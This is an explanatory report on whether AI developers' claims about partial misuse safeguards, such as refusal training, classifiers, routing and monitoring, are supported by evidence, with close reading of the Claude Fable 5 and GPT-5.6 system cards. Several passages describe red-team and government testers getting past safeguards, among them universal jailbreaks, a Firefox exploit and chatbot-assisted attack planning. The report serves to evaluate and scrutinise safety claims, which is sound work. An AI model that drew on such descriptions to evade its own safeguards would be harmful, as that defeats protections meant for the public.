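# False assurance from partial AI misuse safeguards: how safety claims are made, checked and reported

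## Misuse safeguards and the worry about false assurance

A misuse safeguard is any measure an AI developer takes to stop people from using a model to cause harm, such as training a chatbot to refuse certain requests or closing a customer's account. Safeguards matter more as language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, gain skills that could help someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. The safeguards on these models are generally partial, meaning they stop some misuse but a determined attacker can get past them.

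Developers make public claims about how well their safeguards work in launch announcements and in system cards, the reports they publish with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards. Critics worry that these claims produce false assurance, which is confidence in a safeguard beyond what the evidence supports. Anyone can have it, including regulators and the developer's own executives. People who believe a risk is under control have less reason to demand stronger measures or to keep a dangerous capability off the market.

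### The layers between a model and a malicious user

In June 2026 the US AI company Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, and Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with extra safeguards. Fable 5 has been available since, apart from a suspension of under three weeks that June. Anthropic said in its launch post that the model excels at finding and exploiting software flaws and can carry out several stages of a cyberattack. Mythos-class models also beat specialised protein software at predicting how a genetic change affects the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a skill that is useful for gene therapy but could also help someone design dangerous viruses.

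If someone asks Fable 5 for help breaking into a hospital's network, the model itself may decline because its developer trained it to. In refusal training, developers show a model thousands of requests it should not answer so that it learns to recognise similar ones. The method is only partly effective, according to *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, a New York Times article republished in The Spokesman-Review. In one test, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania drew harmful answers from six models for less than $50. They succeeded every time against Meta's and DeepSeek's chatbots and more than 80% of the time against Google's and OpenAI's. Their prompts concerned misinformation, so the rates do not apply to requests about weapons.

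The next layer is a classifier, a smaller AI system that scans requests or answers and blocks those it scores as dangerous. Classifiers make mistakes too, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how the company allows for them. Its engineers set the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, creating a "safety margin" around the harmful ones. An attacker who gets slightly past the boundary then reaches only the harmless material in the margin. The drawback is that the classifiers also block some ordinary questions from honest users.

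When Fable 5 flags a request, the system routes it to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and tells the user. At launch this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, though it covered most questions about biology and chemistry. Routing limits an attacker to what the weaker model will provide, so its value depends on how capable that model is and how well its own safeguards hold. Anthropic has also changed which requests are routed or allowed. By August, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an update had cut fallbacks to Opus 4.8 on biology requests by about 85% in the company's testing. Fable 5.1, released in September, let users search for software vulnerabilities but not develop exploits for them. A claim about the June safeguards is therefore weak evidence about the September ones.

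Some misuse shows up only across many conversations, so developers monitor for it by searching records of past use for suspicious patterns, and they ban the accounts responsible. Anthropic required 30 days' retention of all traffic on its Mythos-class models for this purpose. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, however, eligible customers may use the newer model with no retention until a storage system under their own control is available. Monitoring led Anthropic to Chinese state-sponsored hackers who had used Claude to try to infiltrate roughly 30 companies and government agencies, but the response tends to come late. When the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for the US Congress, covertly tested four chatbots in spring 2026, one company suspended an investigator's account only after testing had ended, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog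 Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026).

In a trusted access program, the developer releases a sensitive capability only to vetted people, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. Anthropic planned a similar program that would give biologists the model without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber safeguards still in place.

Developers call the combination of layers defense in depth. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* uses the phrase for the company's mix of model alignment (training a model to behave as intended), isolated test environments, blocking safeguards and monitoring. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese in a November update on technical safeguards. Every slice has holes, but a stack can offer much stronger protection than one slice.

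Layered safeguards protect better when their failures are independent. If three layers each stop nine attackers in ten, one attacker in a thousand gets through when the failures are independent, but one in ten does when the same skilled attackers beat every layer. An Anthropic spokesperson told The New York Times that "Bypassing one doesn't bypass the others," which amounts to a claim of independence. GAO's test is some evidence against relying on that across the industry. Its investigators triggered safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, including refusals, removal of information and account suspensions, and got past them on all four. They obtained material for a feasible attack from each chatbot in under 12 hours, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. Developers have made their models harder to break, but attackers "still succeed at a high rate", according to the *International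 AI Safety Report 2026*.

### Jailbreaks, uplift, thresholds and residual risk

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. For example, someone who is refused a program that steals passwords might then find a prompt that produces it. If the same technique also produces ransomware, an intrusion plan and most other harmful help in that field, it is a universal jailbreak. The distinction matters because an attacker who finds a universal jailbreak doesn't have to find a separate, narrower one for each task.

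Jailbreak test results are usually reported as rates. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by a specialist testing company, gives the chance that one attempt breaks a model's safeguards against chemical misuse. In late 2026 the figure was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. Those rates are low, but an attacker can try again. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one break would exceed 50% after about 50 tries on the OpenAI model and 12 on the Google one. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from failures, which raises the odds, and developers ban accounts, which lowers them. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* noted that the tracker's chemical and biological results get worse under sustained pressure.

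Bypassing a safeguard is dangerous only if the model then gives the user uplift, meaning more progress towards a harmful goal than their other tools allow. Working out why someone's experiment failed may give them a great deal of uplift, while reciting a textbook they already own gives none. Uplift is hard to measure, and GAO's test of chatbots left its size open. The information the chatbots gave GAO's investigators was not new, but GAO judged that the chatbots had assembled it into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. Anthropic questioned whether the test showed any advantage over an ordinary web search. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring a speed advantage was outside its scope.

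The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a jailbreak rating scale that gives the most weight to the gain over existing tools. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* pointed out that this baseline moves as models improve, so a jailbreak that scores zero one year might have scored higher two years earlier.

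Developers' safety policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. One threshold might be the ability to guide a person with basic biology training through making a known pathogen. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model at its High threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks, and at its Critical threshold the same duty applies during development. An internal advisory group recommends what counts as sufficient, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process. Some policies give an outsider little to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports finding no numerical bar in one developer's framework, only a mention of "a high overall recall rate", where recall is the share of harmful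 requests that a safeguard catches.

Residual risk is the risk of harm that remains after safeguards are in place. If 1,000 people a year seek a model's help with ransomware and the safeguards stop 990, the residual risk comes from what the other ten could do with that help. It depends on who they are and what other defenses they face. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) argues that the chatbots' safeguards in the GAO test were a weak first barrier, and that how much this matters depends on the defenses behind them, most of which are unfinished.

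A developer could try to show that its residual risk is acceptable by writing a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aviation and nuclear power rely on such arguments. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it is difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries.

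### Three different charges

People who complain of false assurance may mean any of three things, and evidence for one often does nothing for the others.

The most direct criticism is that the safeguards do not do what the developer says. Testing can settle this if it covers the same model version, type of harm and kind of attacker as the developer's claim. GAO tested consumer chatbots available in spring 2026, before Fable 5 existed, so its results cannot refute anything Anthropic wrote about Fable 5. GAO also acknowledged that it had run too few trials to reach statistical significance or compare platforms, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). Its results do refute any general claim that mainstream chatbots could not be made to help plan an attack.

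How much assurance a safety claim gives depends on its wording. Anthropic's deployment standard, as the 2025 reviewers quoted it, called for tests showing that attackers were "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit" information that "greatly increases" their ability to cause catastrophe. A developer could meet that standard and still see several jailbreaks a month. Findings about one company also can't be assumed to apply to others. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for under $300.

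The charge of misreading is that a safety claim is true but its audience takes it to mean more than it says. Anthropic's launch post shows how this could happen. The company wrote that its classifiers prevent Fable 5 "from making any progress" on a set of cyberattack tasks, and the note under the chart adds that the evaluations "did not involve attempts to evade safeguards." Both statements can be true, but a reader who notices only the first will think the result covers jailbreaks. The company also calls the model "safe for general use" at the start of the post, and writes much further down that it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described the model as launching with "safeguards that prevent everyday coders from using the model to hack infrastructure". "Everyday coders" may be a fair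 limit on the claim, but readers can easily miss it.

More jailbreak tests cannot prove that people misread safety claims, because they don't measure what people believe. That evidence would have to come from surveys of officials and customers, the wording of briefings and purchasing decisions, and a large sample of press coverage. A single news summary shows only that a qualification can be lost in retelling. Some measures are easier to misread than others. Anthropic argued in a November 2026 paper, covered in Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, that refusal rates and single-prompt tests may not reveal how models behave in real use. People who read an accurate refusal rate could therefore still be overconfident about a model's safety.

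The remaining charge is that a partial safeguard reduces the pressure for stronger measures and so makes them less likely, even when the claim about it is true and everyone understands it. Strictly, this is not false assurance, since nobody's confidence exceeds the evidence. It resembles risk compensation, in which people take more risk because they feel protected, such as by driving faster after fastening a seat belt. Economists call this the Peltzman effect when the extra risk offsets the benefit of a safety rule. Testing the charge requires a comparison with what developers or governments would have done without the safeguard, which nobody can observe directly.

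Anthropic's releases show the mechanism within one company. In April 2026 it gave the first Mythos-class model only to a limited group and said it hoped to offer such capabilities to everyone once its safeguards could "reliably prevent misuse." In June it judged the safeguards robust enough and released Fable 5. The safeguards changed the decision, as Anthropic had said they would. Whether that was a mistake depends on how much risk remained at release, which the sequence of events alone doesn't show. Whether safeguards also reduce political pressure for regulation is a separate question with its own evidence.

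### The case for imperfect safeguards

Defenders of partial safeguards reasonably reply that most people who might misuse a model are not determined experts, so a measure that turns most of them away prevents real harm even if the best attackers get through. Other security fields also use imperfect defenses, such as locks and spam filters. A safeguard that only delays an attacker can be useful too. Anthropic says it aims to make any remaining jailbreak slow and costly enough that the company can detect and stop the attacker before the technique spreads.

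Withholding a model also has drawbacks, because the skills that help a criminal find a software flaw help its owner fix it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a brief "defender's window" in which AI could give defenders an advantage, and asks policymakers to establish safeguards now and strengthen them as they learn, so that "perfect does not become the enemy of good."

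This reply is most convincing where harm comes in many small pieces. A safeguard that stops 99 of every 100 would-be fraudsters removes most of the fraud, unless the last one commits far more than the others would have. With biological weapons, the number of attackers matters much less, because one success could outweigh every prevented attempt, and the person who gets through is likely to be among the most capable. A lock also works partly because there are neighbours, alarms and police behind it, so the lock analogy holds only if a partial safeguard on a model has some equivalent. Both sides accept that safeguards are imperfect, so the main question is how bad the worst remaining misuse would be and what else would stop it.

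### Questions for judging a safeguard claim

Someone judging a particular claim has to answer these, roughly in this order:

1. What exactly does the developer say its safeguards do, for which model, and against what kind of attacker?
2. Which harms does the evidence cover, and which does it leave out?
3. If testers found no universal jailbreak, how hard did they look, and what could they have missed?
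4. Who checked the claim, with what access, and on whose terms?
5. If someone has broken the safeguards in public since launch, what did the break let them do that they could not do before?
6. Could an attacker get the same help from another model?
7. Does the protection justify releasing the capability, given the residual risk?
8. Has the claim made stronger measures less likely?
9. What does the law oblige the developer to disclose?
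10. How should the developer describe the risk that remains?

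## What a developer's safeguard claim says

Suppose a developer announces that its safeguards block 99% of attacks. The figure sounds precise, but a reader can't tell from it whether the attackers wanted phishing emails or help with a pathogen, or whether they were bored teenagers or professionals with a month to spare. To judge the claim, the reader needs six pieces of information:

1. the harm the developer has in mind
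2. the attacker, meaning their skill, time and access
3. the model version and settings that testers used
4. the evidence, such as hours of testing or a success rate
5. how confident the developer is
6. the comparison, which might be with no safeguards, with the developer's older models or with rivals

Few headlines have room for all six parts, so a missing part isn't a sign of bad faith. It becomes a problem when readers assume too much about what was left out. The missing part is often in the system card. For Claude Fable 5, the relevant pages begin on page 65.

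### What would make the wording false

A quick way to see how much a developer has committed itself to is to ask what would prove its sentence wrong.

Some claims are categorical, such as "safe for general use" in Anthropic's launch post for Fable 5. One serious misuse would make the literal claim false. Anthropic itself has doubts about preventing every jailbreak, so the phrase has to mean "safe enough", and nobody can disprove that until Anthropic states how safe is enough.

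Comparative claims are easier to test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the safeguards on the GPT-5.6 models as "our most robust yet". That would be false if an older OpenAI model's safeguards held up better against the same attacks. But the claim can be true of poor safeguards, because it compares them only with OpenAI's earlier ones, and not with a minimum standard or other developers' safeguards.

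OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk implies a threshold. The claim is false if the remaining risk exceeds that threshold, but OpenAI decides what is sufficient. An outsider could challenge the claim by showing that the company skipped its own process, or by pointing to a disaster that nobody would call acceptable, but would otherwise have little basis for disputing it.

Claims that report the result of a search for weaknesses are the most factual kind and the easiest to read too much into. Anthropic wrote that its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to break the safeguards, produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours. This claim covers only those hours, so it would still be true if someone found a universal jailbreak later. Only an error about those hours, such as a successful submission that Anthropic had missed, would make it false. How much an unsuccessful search shows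 about the safeguards is a separate question.

A developer that uses precautionary wording commits itself to almost nothing about the model. OpenAI treats GPT-5.6 as High in biology because it scored above the company's indicative thresholds on three of four tests, and adds that further laboratory studies might change the conclusion. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but noted that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" (Anthropic, 2026). Such statements describe what the model may be able to do and how the developer will act. They are false if the developer fails to apply the stricter safeguards, but they contain no information on whether those safeguards work.

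### Claude Fable 5

"Safe for general use" gives one of the six parts, the model. Later in the launch post, Anthropic lists the harms as cyberattacks, dangerous biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a rival model on Fable's answers). It describes the attackers as motivated people who make sustained and sophisticated attempts, and its evidence includes the bug bounty and tests by outside organisations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model changes the meaning of some of these details.

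The bug bounty differs most from what a reader of the launch post would assume. Participants attacked the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 behind very similar safeguards, rather than Fable 5. The classifier was the same, but the probe, a detector that reads the model's internal activity and selects traffic for the classifier to examine, was a different one trained on Opus 4.8. The figure of 1,000 hours is also an estimate. Participants made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic believes corresponds to "on the order of 1,000 hours", and the launch post reported this as "over 1,000 hours". A smaller private competition did target Fable 5 and drew 2,000 submissions, none of them successful.

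The use of a stand-in model also affects Anthropic's statement in the post that, on complex and realistic tasks, it had "not yet seen successful jailbreaks on our production system". According to the card, Trajectory Labs, a testing company, found a jailbreak that let it exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser, using Opus 4.8 behind Fable's safeguards. Adapting the technique to the launch version of the safeguards took five days. The statement still holds because Opus 4.8 with Fable's safeguards is not the production system, but most of the bounty hours weren't spent on the production system either. Anthropic counted tests on the stand-in when the result was good, but its wording excluded them when the result was bad. This may be an accident of drafting, and Trajectory Labs found no universal jailbreak, but the same rule should apply to both results.

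The card makes a better claim about the attacker than the post does, because it is specific enough to be proved wrong. Anthropic expects its cyber safeguards to "hold up for several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, came close to checking this. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that drew answers to single questions about offensive hacking. After roughly two more days, they could sometimes get Fable 5 through several steps of an attack, though not reliably through a long one. Anthropic doesn't define "hold up". The safeguards held up if the term means preventing a complete attack, but not if it means preventing any useful help. In the post, Anthropic described the same result as progress towards a universal jailbreak.

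Anthropic expresses less confidence in the card than in the launch post, especially about biology. In the card's summary, it calls breaking the cyber safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". For known biological and chemical weapons, it calls the remaining catastrophic risk "low but still not negligible". For novel weapons, it calls the risk low, but "higher than for any previous model, and with significant uncertainty". It adds that a determined, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of gaining access to the model's biological abilities without any safeguards, for example by stealing the model, although it doesn't think such states currently prioritize this. None of these ratings appears in the launch post, so a biosecurity official who read only the post would miss them.

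Anthropic's claims also differ in which models they compare Fable 5 with. Anthropic's automated attacker completed 5% of a set of short hacking tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7. This is good evidence that Fable's safeguards work better than those on Anthropic's earlier models. When a US government order led Anthropic to suspend the model in June, the company made a broader claim. In a statement that IT-Online reprinted, it said the safeguards were "substantially more effective than those of any previously deployed model" and that they made Fable's risks "comparable" to those of models already on the market. The claim about every previous model may be right, but a reader can't confirm it from the card's section on breaking the safeguards, where Anthropic names only its own models for comparison. The claim that Fable's risks are "comparable" is much weaker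 than a claim that Fable is safe, because it would hold even if every model on the market were dangerous.

Some hedges do reach the press. IT-Online published Anthropic's whole statement, including the admission that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks. *Behold Mythos!*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported Anthropic's warning that its precautions are not perfect. That hedge is easy to repeat because it is short and fits any product, but it is much less useful than the fact that the bounty hours were spent on a different model.

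### GPT-5.6

*Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), which OpenAI published on June 26 for a limited release, says the company's flagship model, Sol, launched with "our most robust safety stack to date". OpenAI published the full system card on July 9 with the broad release of GPT-5.6, along with a post that promised "our most robust safeguards yet", according to a copy hosted by Tabbit.

The June post makes weaker claims in its body than in its opening. OpenAI wrote that "No single safeguard is sufficient against determined or adaptive misuse" and that it aimed to make prohibited hacking "more difficult, uncertain, and detectable". It also conceded that no evaluation can represent every product configuration or multi-step attack. There would be little to dispute if the headline had promised only to make attacks more difficult and easier to detect.

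OpenAI's July card is fairly specific about harms and attackers. In cybersecurity, OpenAI wants to prevent three catastrophes: an intrusion into industrial control systems, a self-spreading exploit for widely used software, and a multi-billion-dollar break-in at international banks. It also wants to stop small, poorly funded groups from attacking large numbers of badly defended targets. A claim about "severe harm" in this card therefore refers mainly to events of that size, and doesn't imply that the safeguards would stop a single theft from one company.

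Safeguards also differ between models in the GPT-5.6 family. OpenAI added classifiers that watch the model's internal activity and can pause an answer partway through, but only on Sol and the mid-sized Terra. The smallest model, Luna, doesn't have them, although OpenAI rates all three as High in both biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI says it matched each model's safeguards to its capabilities, which is sensible, but a buyer of Luna shouldn't assume that test results for Sol apply to it.

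The claim to be the most robust yet is hard to pin down, because the card's comparisons with GPT-5.5 mostly take one layer at a time. Several layers did not improve:

| Layer | GPT-5.6 Sol compared with GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- |
| Safe answers to the most severe biology requests, from training alone | 94.3%, down from 95.8% |
| Safe answers to dual-use biology requests, from training alone | 91.1%, down from 92.6% |
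| Resistance to OpenAI's own jailbreak test, without the other safeguards | Similar |
| The reasoning model that reviews flagged conversations | Comparable in offline tests |
| Potentially harmful cyber activity blocked | Roughly ten times more than with previous models |

The last row best supports the headline, but it measures only how much the system blocks. A system can block ten times as much by being stricter with everyone and still fail against a clever attacker. The card also has direct evidence on such attackers. OpenAI's automated search, which used over 700,000 hours of computing on high-end chips, found a universal jailbreak that at first let the model solve 10% of a set of hacking tasks with the safeguards on. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the model solved none of the tasks using that jailbreak, but this result covers only that one attack.

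In every round of testing so far, UK AISI's testers found universal jailbreaks for hacking, often within hours. Some allowed long tasks such as developing exploits, with no apparent loss of capability. The testers had help that a criminal wouldn't have, including the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and live feedback from the classifiers. OpenAI worked to fix the specific jailbreaks before launch, but UK AISI expects more testing to turn up similar ones.

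This finding is in the card's safeguards section but not in the list of the "six most important things to know" that opens the card. In that list, OpenAI says only that outside testers looked for gaps and that it fixes reported jailbreaks. The June post doesn't mention UK AISI either, though OpenAI may not have had all the results by then. Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 in limited preview pending US goverment sign off* and Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Previews GPT-5.6 Sol And New Model Family* both carried the "most robust" line at the time of the June preview. Neither could have reported on the card, which came out two weeks later, so a claim can reach readers without its qualifications even when journalists are careful.

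OpenAI can answer that a jailbreak is only one step. It argues that serious hacking takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges, that account reviews can catch someone along the way, and that it reserves the most sensitive abilities for vetted users. By that argument, the risk could be sufficiently minimized even though UK AISI keeps finding jailbreaks. But those jailbreaks worked across long tasks, which weakens the point about many exchanges and makes the argument depend more on account reviews and restricted access. In the card, OpenAI doesn't say what result would have led it to judge the safeguards insufficient.

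### What developers count as adequate

The standard for "sufficient" should come from the developer's safety framework, the policy that sets its capability thresholds. A claim that a model "meets our framework" needs a date because these frameworks change quickly. Anthropic alone put five new versions into effect between February and July 2026.

Anthropic has changed the kind of safeguard standard it uses. Under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from May 2025, the company could release a model past a capability threshold once it had put in place a defined set of protections called ASL-3. Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which are more demanding. Under these recommendations, developers "should make a strong argument" that their products won't significantly increase the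 likelihood of catastrophic harm by users or thieves. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own, because if a careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful ones might set the pace of development.

For known biological and chemical weapons, the gap between Anthropic's plan and its recommendation is small, and it expects to meet both but does not guarantee it. For novel weapons, the gap is wide. Anthropic recommends that even well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to jailbreak a model reliably or misuse a stolen one, while its own plan is to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses. Anthropic judged that the model underlying Fable 5 falls short of the novel-weapons threshold, but called this a "much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. If it had judged that the model met the threshold,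 it would have struggled to make the strong argument, given what it wrote about a determined state's chances.

No such threshold required the cyber safeguards that dominated Fable's launch. Anthropic placed the model in the lower of its two cyber risk tiers and said it had chosen to add the extra safeguards.

The other three developers' standards below come from frameworks they published in 2025, and they may have revised them since.

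| Developer | Standard for release | What an outsider could check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic (July 2026), known biological and chemical weapons | Classifiers at least as robust as its first generation, along with access controls, bug bounties and security for the model itself | Whether new classifiers resist attack as well as the old ones did |
| OpenAI (as applied in July 2026) | Safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm | Whether the public summary fits the conclusion |
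| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | An internal body judges the safety case adequate | Very little, unless the company publishes the safety case |
| Meta (February 2025) | No release of a high-risk model until mitigations bring the risk down to moderate | Whether the model still gives significant uplift with its safeguards on |
| xAI (August 2025) | The model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests | The rate itself, if xAI shares the requests |

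xAI's is the only one with a number, so it is the easiest to fail visibly. That doesn't make it the strictest. A model that answers 1 in 25 restricted requests would pass, and a patient attacker would get an answer fairly soon. The result also depends on who wrote the requests and how hard they tried. The vaguer standards can take account of more evidence, at the cost of leaving the verdict almost entirely to the company.

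### Do the published results support the claims?

In June 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who tracks AI companies' safety practices, reviewed the evaluation reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and concluded that they mostly don't support the companies' claims that their models lack dangerous abilities. His main complaint was that the companies reported test results, often strong ones, and then declared the model not too dangerous without explaining how the results supported that conclusion. He also thought their tests were too weak to bring out what the models could do. Claims that safeguards work are a different kind of claim, but they lack the same explanation.

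In their reporting on dangerous abilities, the 2026 cards partly address his complaint. OpenAI now gives an indicative threshold for each biology test and often explains where it came from, so readers can see the threshold and disagree with it. For example, OpenAI followed expert advice in setting a threshold of 0.600 on a test of predicting which altered virus shells will assemble, and Sol scored 0.529.

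Claims about safeguards still lack a minimum passing score. OpenAI reports that its monitoring system caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cyber cases in its evaluation set. The set contains many deliberately difficult cases, so the cyber figure doesn't mean that one attack in five gets through. But OpenAI publishes no minimum, so a reader can't tell whether a score of 70% would have delayed the launch. Reviewers had the same problem in 2025 with another framework, where they found only "a high overall recall rate".

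Neither company replies directly to Stein-Perlman in its documents, but both offer a defence. OpenAI says its published account summarises an internal report and leaves out details that could help attackers. Anthropic says the field is moving too fast for it to specify in advance which tests and protections will be needed, and acknowledges that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. It would prefer outside bodies to decide whose arguments are adequate. OpenAI's reason is a good one for withholding the details of attacks but a poor one for withholding a pass mark, since an attacker learns very little from knowing that a company required its monitor to catch, say, 75% of a test set. Anthropic's reason is stronger for future models than for one it is about to release, because by then it has seen the test results and decided they were good enough.

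## Which harms the evidence covers

A developer that calls a model "safer" may mean it is less likely to write a racist joke, or less likely to help someone spread a virus. Developers test for both and often publish the results in the same document, so readers can easily mistake evidence about one for evidence about the other.

### Brand safety and catastrophic misuse

Advertisers use the term brand safety for keeping a company's name away from offensive material. For a chatbot, it means preventing output that is offensive or upsetting, or that embarrasses the developer. Catastrophic misuse means using a model to cause harm on a mass scale, for instance with a pathogen or an attack on a power grid.

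A tester can judge a slur or a gory description by reading it, because the output itself is the harm. An answer that helps someone make a weapon is usually only one small contribution to a long project. A paragraph about growing cells might help a vaccine laboratory or a poisoner, or it might contain nothing new to either. To judge its uplift, meaning how much it helped, a tester has to know who received it, what other tools they had and what they still needed.

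"Brand safety" is an unfair name for some of this work, because encouraging self-harm or sexualising children seriously harms people, whatever it does to a company's reputation. As with offensive content, though, a single bad answer can be enough to cause these harms.

### What a refusal rate measures

A refusal rate is the share of test requests that a model declines to answer. It is a suitable measure when the harm is in the output itself. *MinorBench* (2025), a test of how well chatbots protect children, counts how often six models refuse 299 prompts under four different sets of background instructions. More refusals mean better protection, provided the prompts resemble what children actually ask.

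Refusal rates on public test sets such as JailbreakBench directly inform model cards and safety policy documents, according to *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025). JailbreakBench contains 100 harmful prompts, one of which asks how to tamper with voting machines. A model that refuses all of them can recognise blunt requests, but the result doesn't show how it would respond to someone who had planned for a refusal.

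The same refusal rate can also leave very different levels of danger, depending on how many times an attacker can ask. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, relying on training alone, answered safely 94.3% of the time on the most severe biology requests. Suppose an attacker needs ten prohibited answers and each request has a 5.7% chance of getting one. The chance of getting all ten is below one in a trillion if the attacker asks once for each, and about 58% if they can ask 50 times for each. The example shows how much the danger depends on whether the developer notices and bans someone who keeps asking. It isn't an estimate of Sol's risk, because real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI chose difficult prompts and left its other safeguards off.

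OpenAI makes a related argument about biology, saying it is "less concerned about a single model response bypassing one defensive layer" because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps, which it thinks frequent refusals or bans would disrupt. If OpenAI is right, one harmful answer is weak evidence of danger and, by the same reasoning, a high rate of safe answers to single requests is weak evidence of safety.

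The best-known refusal figure dates from March 2023, when OpenAI launched GPT-4. The company said that on its internal tests the model was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content, and presented this as a result of six months spent making GPT-4 "safer and more aligned". The figure measured a relative drop in answers to a mixed set of forbidden requests, though a reader could reasonably take it to mean that GPT-4 was safer in general. If GPT-3.5 had answered 50 in 100, GPT-4 would have answered nine. The figure also didn't account for GPT-4 being much more capable, which might have made any dangerous answers it did give more useful.

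Older tests of disallowed content became too easy. In its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI said it would soon stop publishing its standard set and report a harder one, with longer conversations that better represent real use. The harder set better measures how a model handles disallowed content, but it doesn't measure uplift.

### The evidence on GPT-5.6

The card for GPT-5.6 contains both kinds of evidence, about 60 pages apart. Near the start, OpenAI reports how often the models avoid breaking its content policies in conversations that earlier models had handled badly. Sol scored 0.982 on hate (which now includes harassment), 0.948 on sexual content and 0.708 on gore. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.800 on gore. OpenAI ran these tests without its system-level safeguards, so the scores don't measure how often ChatGPT users see such content. In an August update, OpenAI reported that Sol scored 0.765 on gore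 and 0.914 on sexual content, and said it applies an extra safeguard outside the model against graphic erotic content.

OpenAI also estimated how often ordinary users would see disallowed replies. It took past conversations with GPT-5.5, had Sol rewrite the final reply and used an automated grader to label the results. It forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies would violate its harassment policy, and that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07%. These forecasts are good evidence about everyday use but almost none about biological weapons, because a random sample of conversations is unlikely to include anyone planning an attack.

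The evidence on biology begins with tests of what the model can do. On 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, Sol scored 55.5%, while human experts averaged 22.1%. It scored 43.5% on correcting errors in published laboratory protocols, below the threshold of 54%. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risk, tested Sol with the biology filters off and concluded that it could give substantial uplift to some people, including laboratory experts with little computing experience, although it had important limitations in judgment and communication. A high score on these tests is a reason for concern, but the tests don't measure whether the safeguards work.

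To connect capabilities with safeguards, OpenAI would need to compare how far people get towards a harmful goal with the protected product and with other tools. The card mentions earlier laboratory uplift studies but gives no results from one on GPT-5.6. OpenAI went beyond ordinary refusal tests by writing four scenarios involving novel biological threats and having testers attempt six related tasks. Its safeguards caught 93.5% of the key prompts in early tests, but this figure doesn't show how far the testers got with the rest.

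The cyber evidence comes closer to measuring misuse. Sol responded safely to 98.1% of test requests drawn from real use, compared with 92.8% for GPT-5.5, and to 99.8% of synthetic requests. UK AISI also found universal jailbreaks, which is compatible with these scores because its testers were experts trying to defeat the safeguards.

OpenAI's automated jailbreak search is more informative than its refusal scores because it measured how many hacking tasks an attacker could complete. With blocking turned off, Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks under the best jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced its ability. The low success rates with blocking on therefore came from the safeguards.

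Sol's hacking ability had also grown. UK AISI found that it completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in seven of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5, although the test networks were simpler than real ones. Readers can't tell from Sol's higher refusal score whether its safeguards improved enough to make up for this.

| Result for GPT-5.6 Sol | What it supports | What it leaves open |
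| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.708 on gore, other safeguards off | The model's training handles difficult gore requests worse than GPT-5.5's did | How often users see gore, and anything about weapons |
| 8.6 harassment violations forecast per 100,000 replies | Ordinary users will rarely see harassment | How the model responds to a determined attacker |
| 94.3% safe answers to severe biology requests | Training alone stops most of the requests tested | Whether a persistent person would get useful help |
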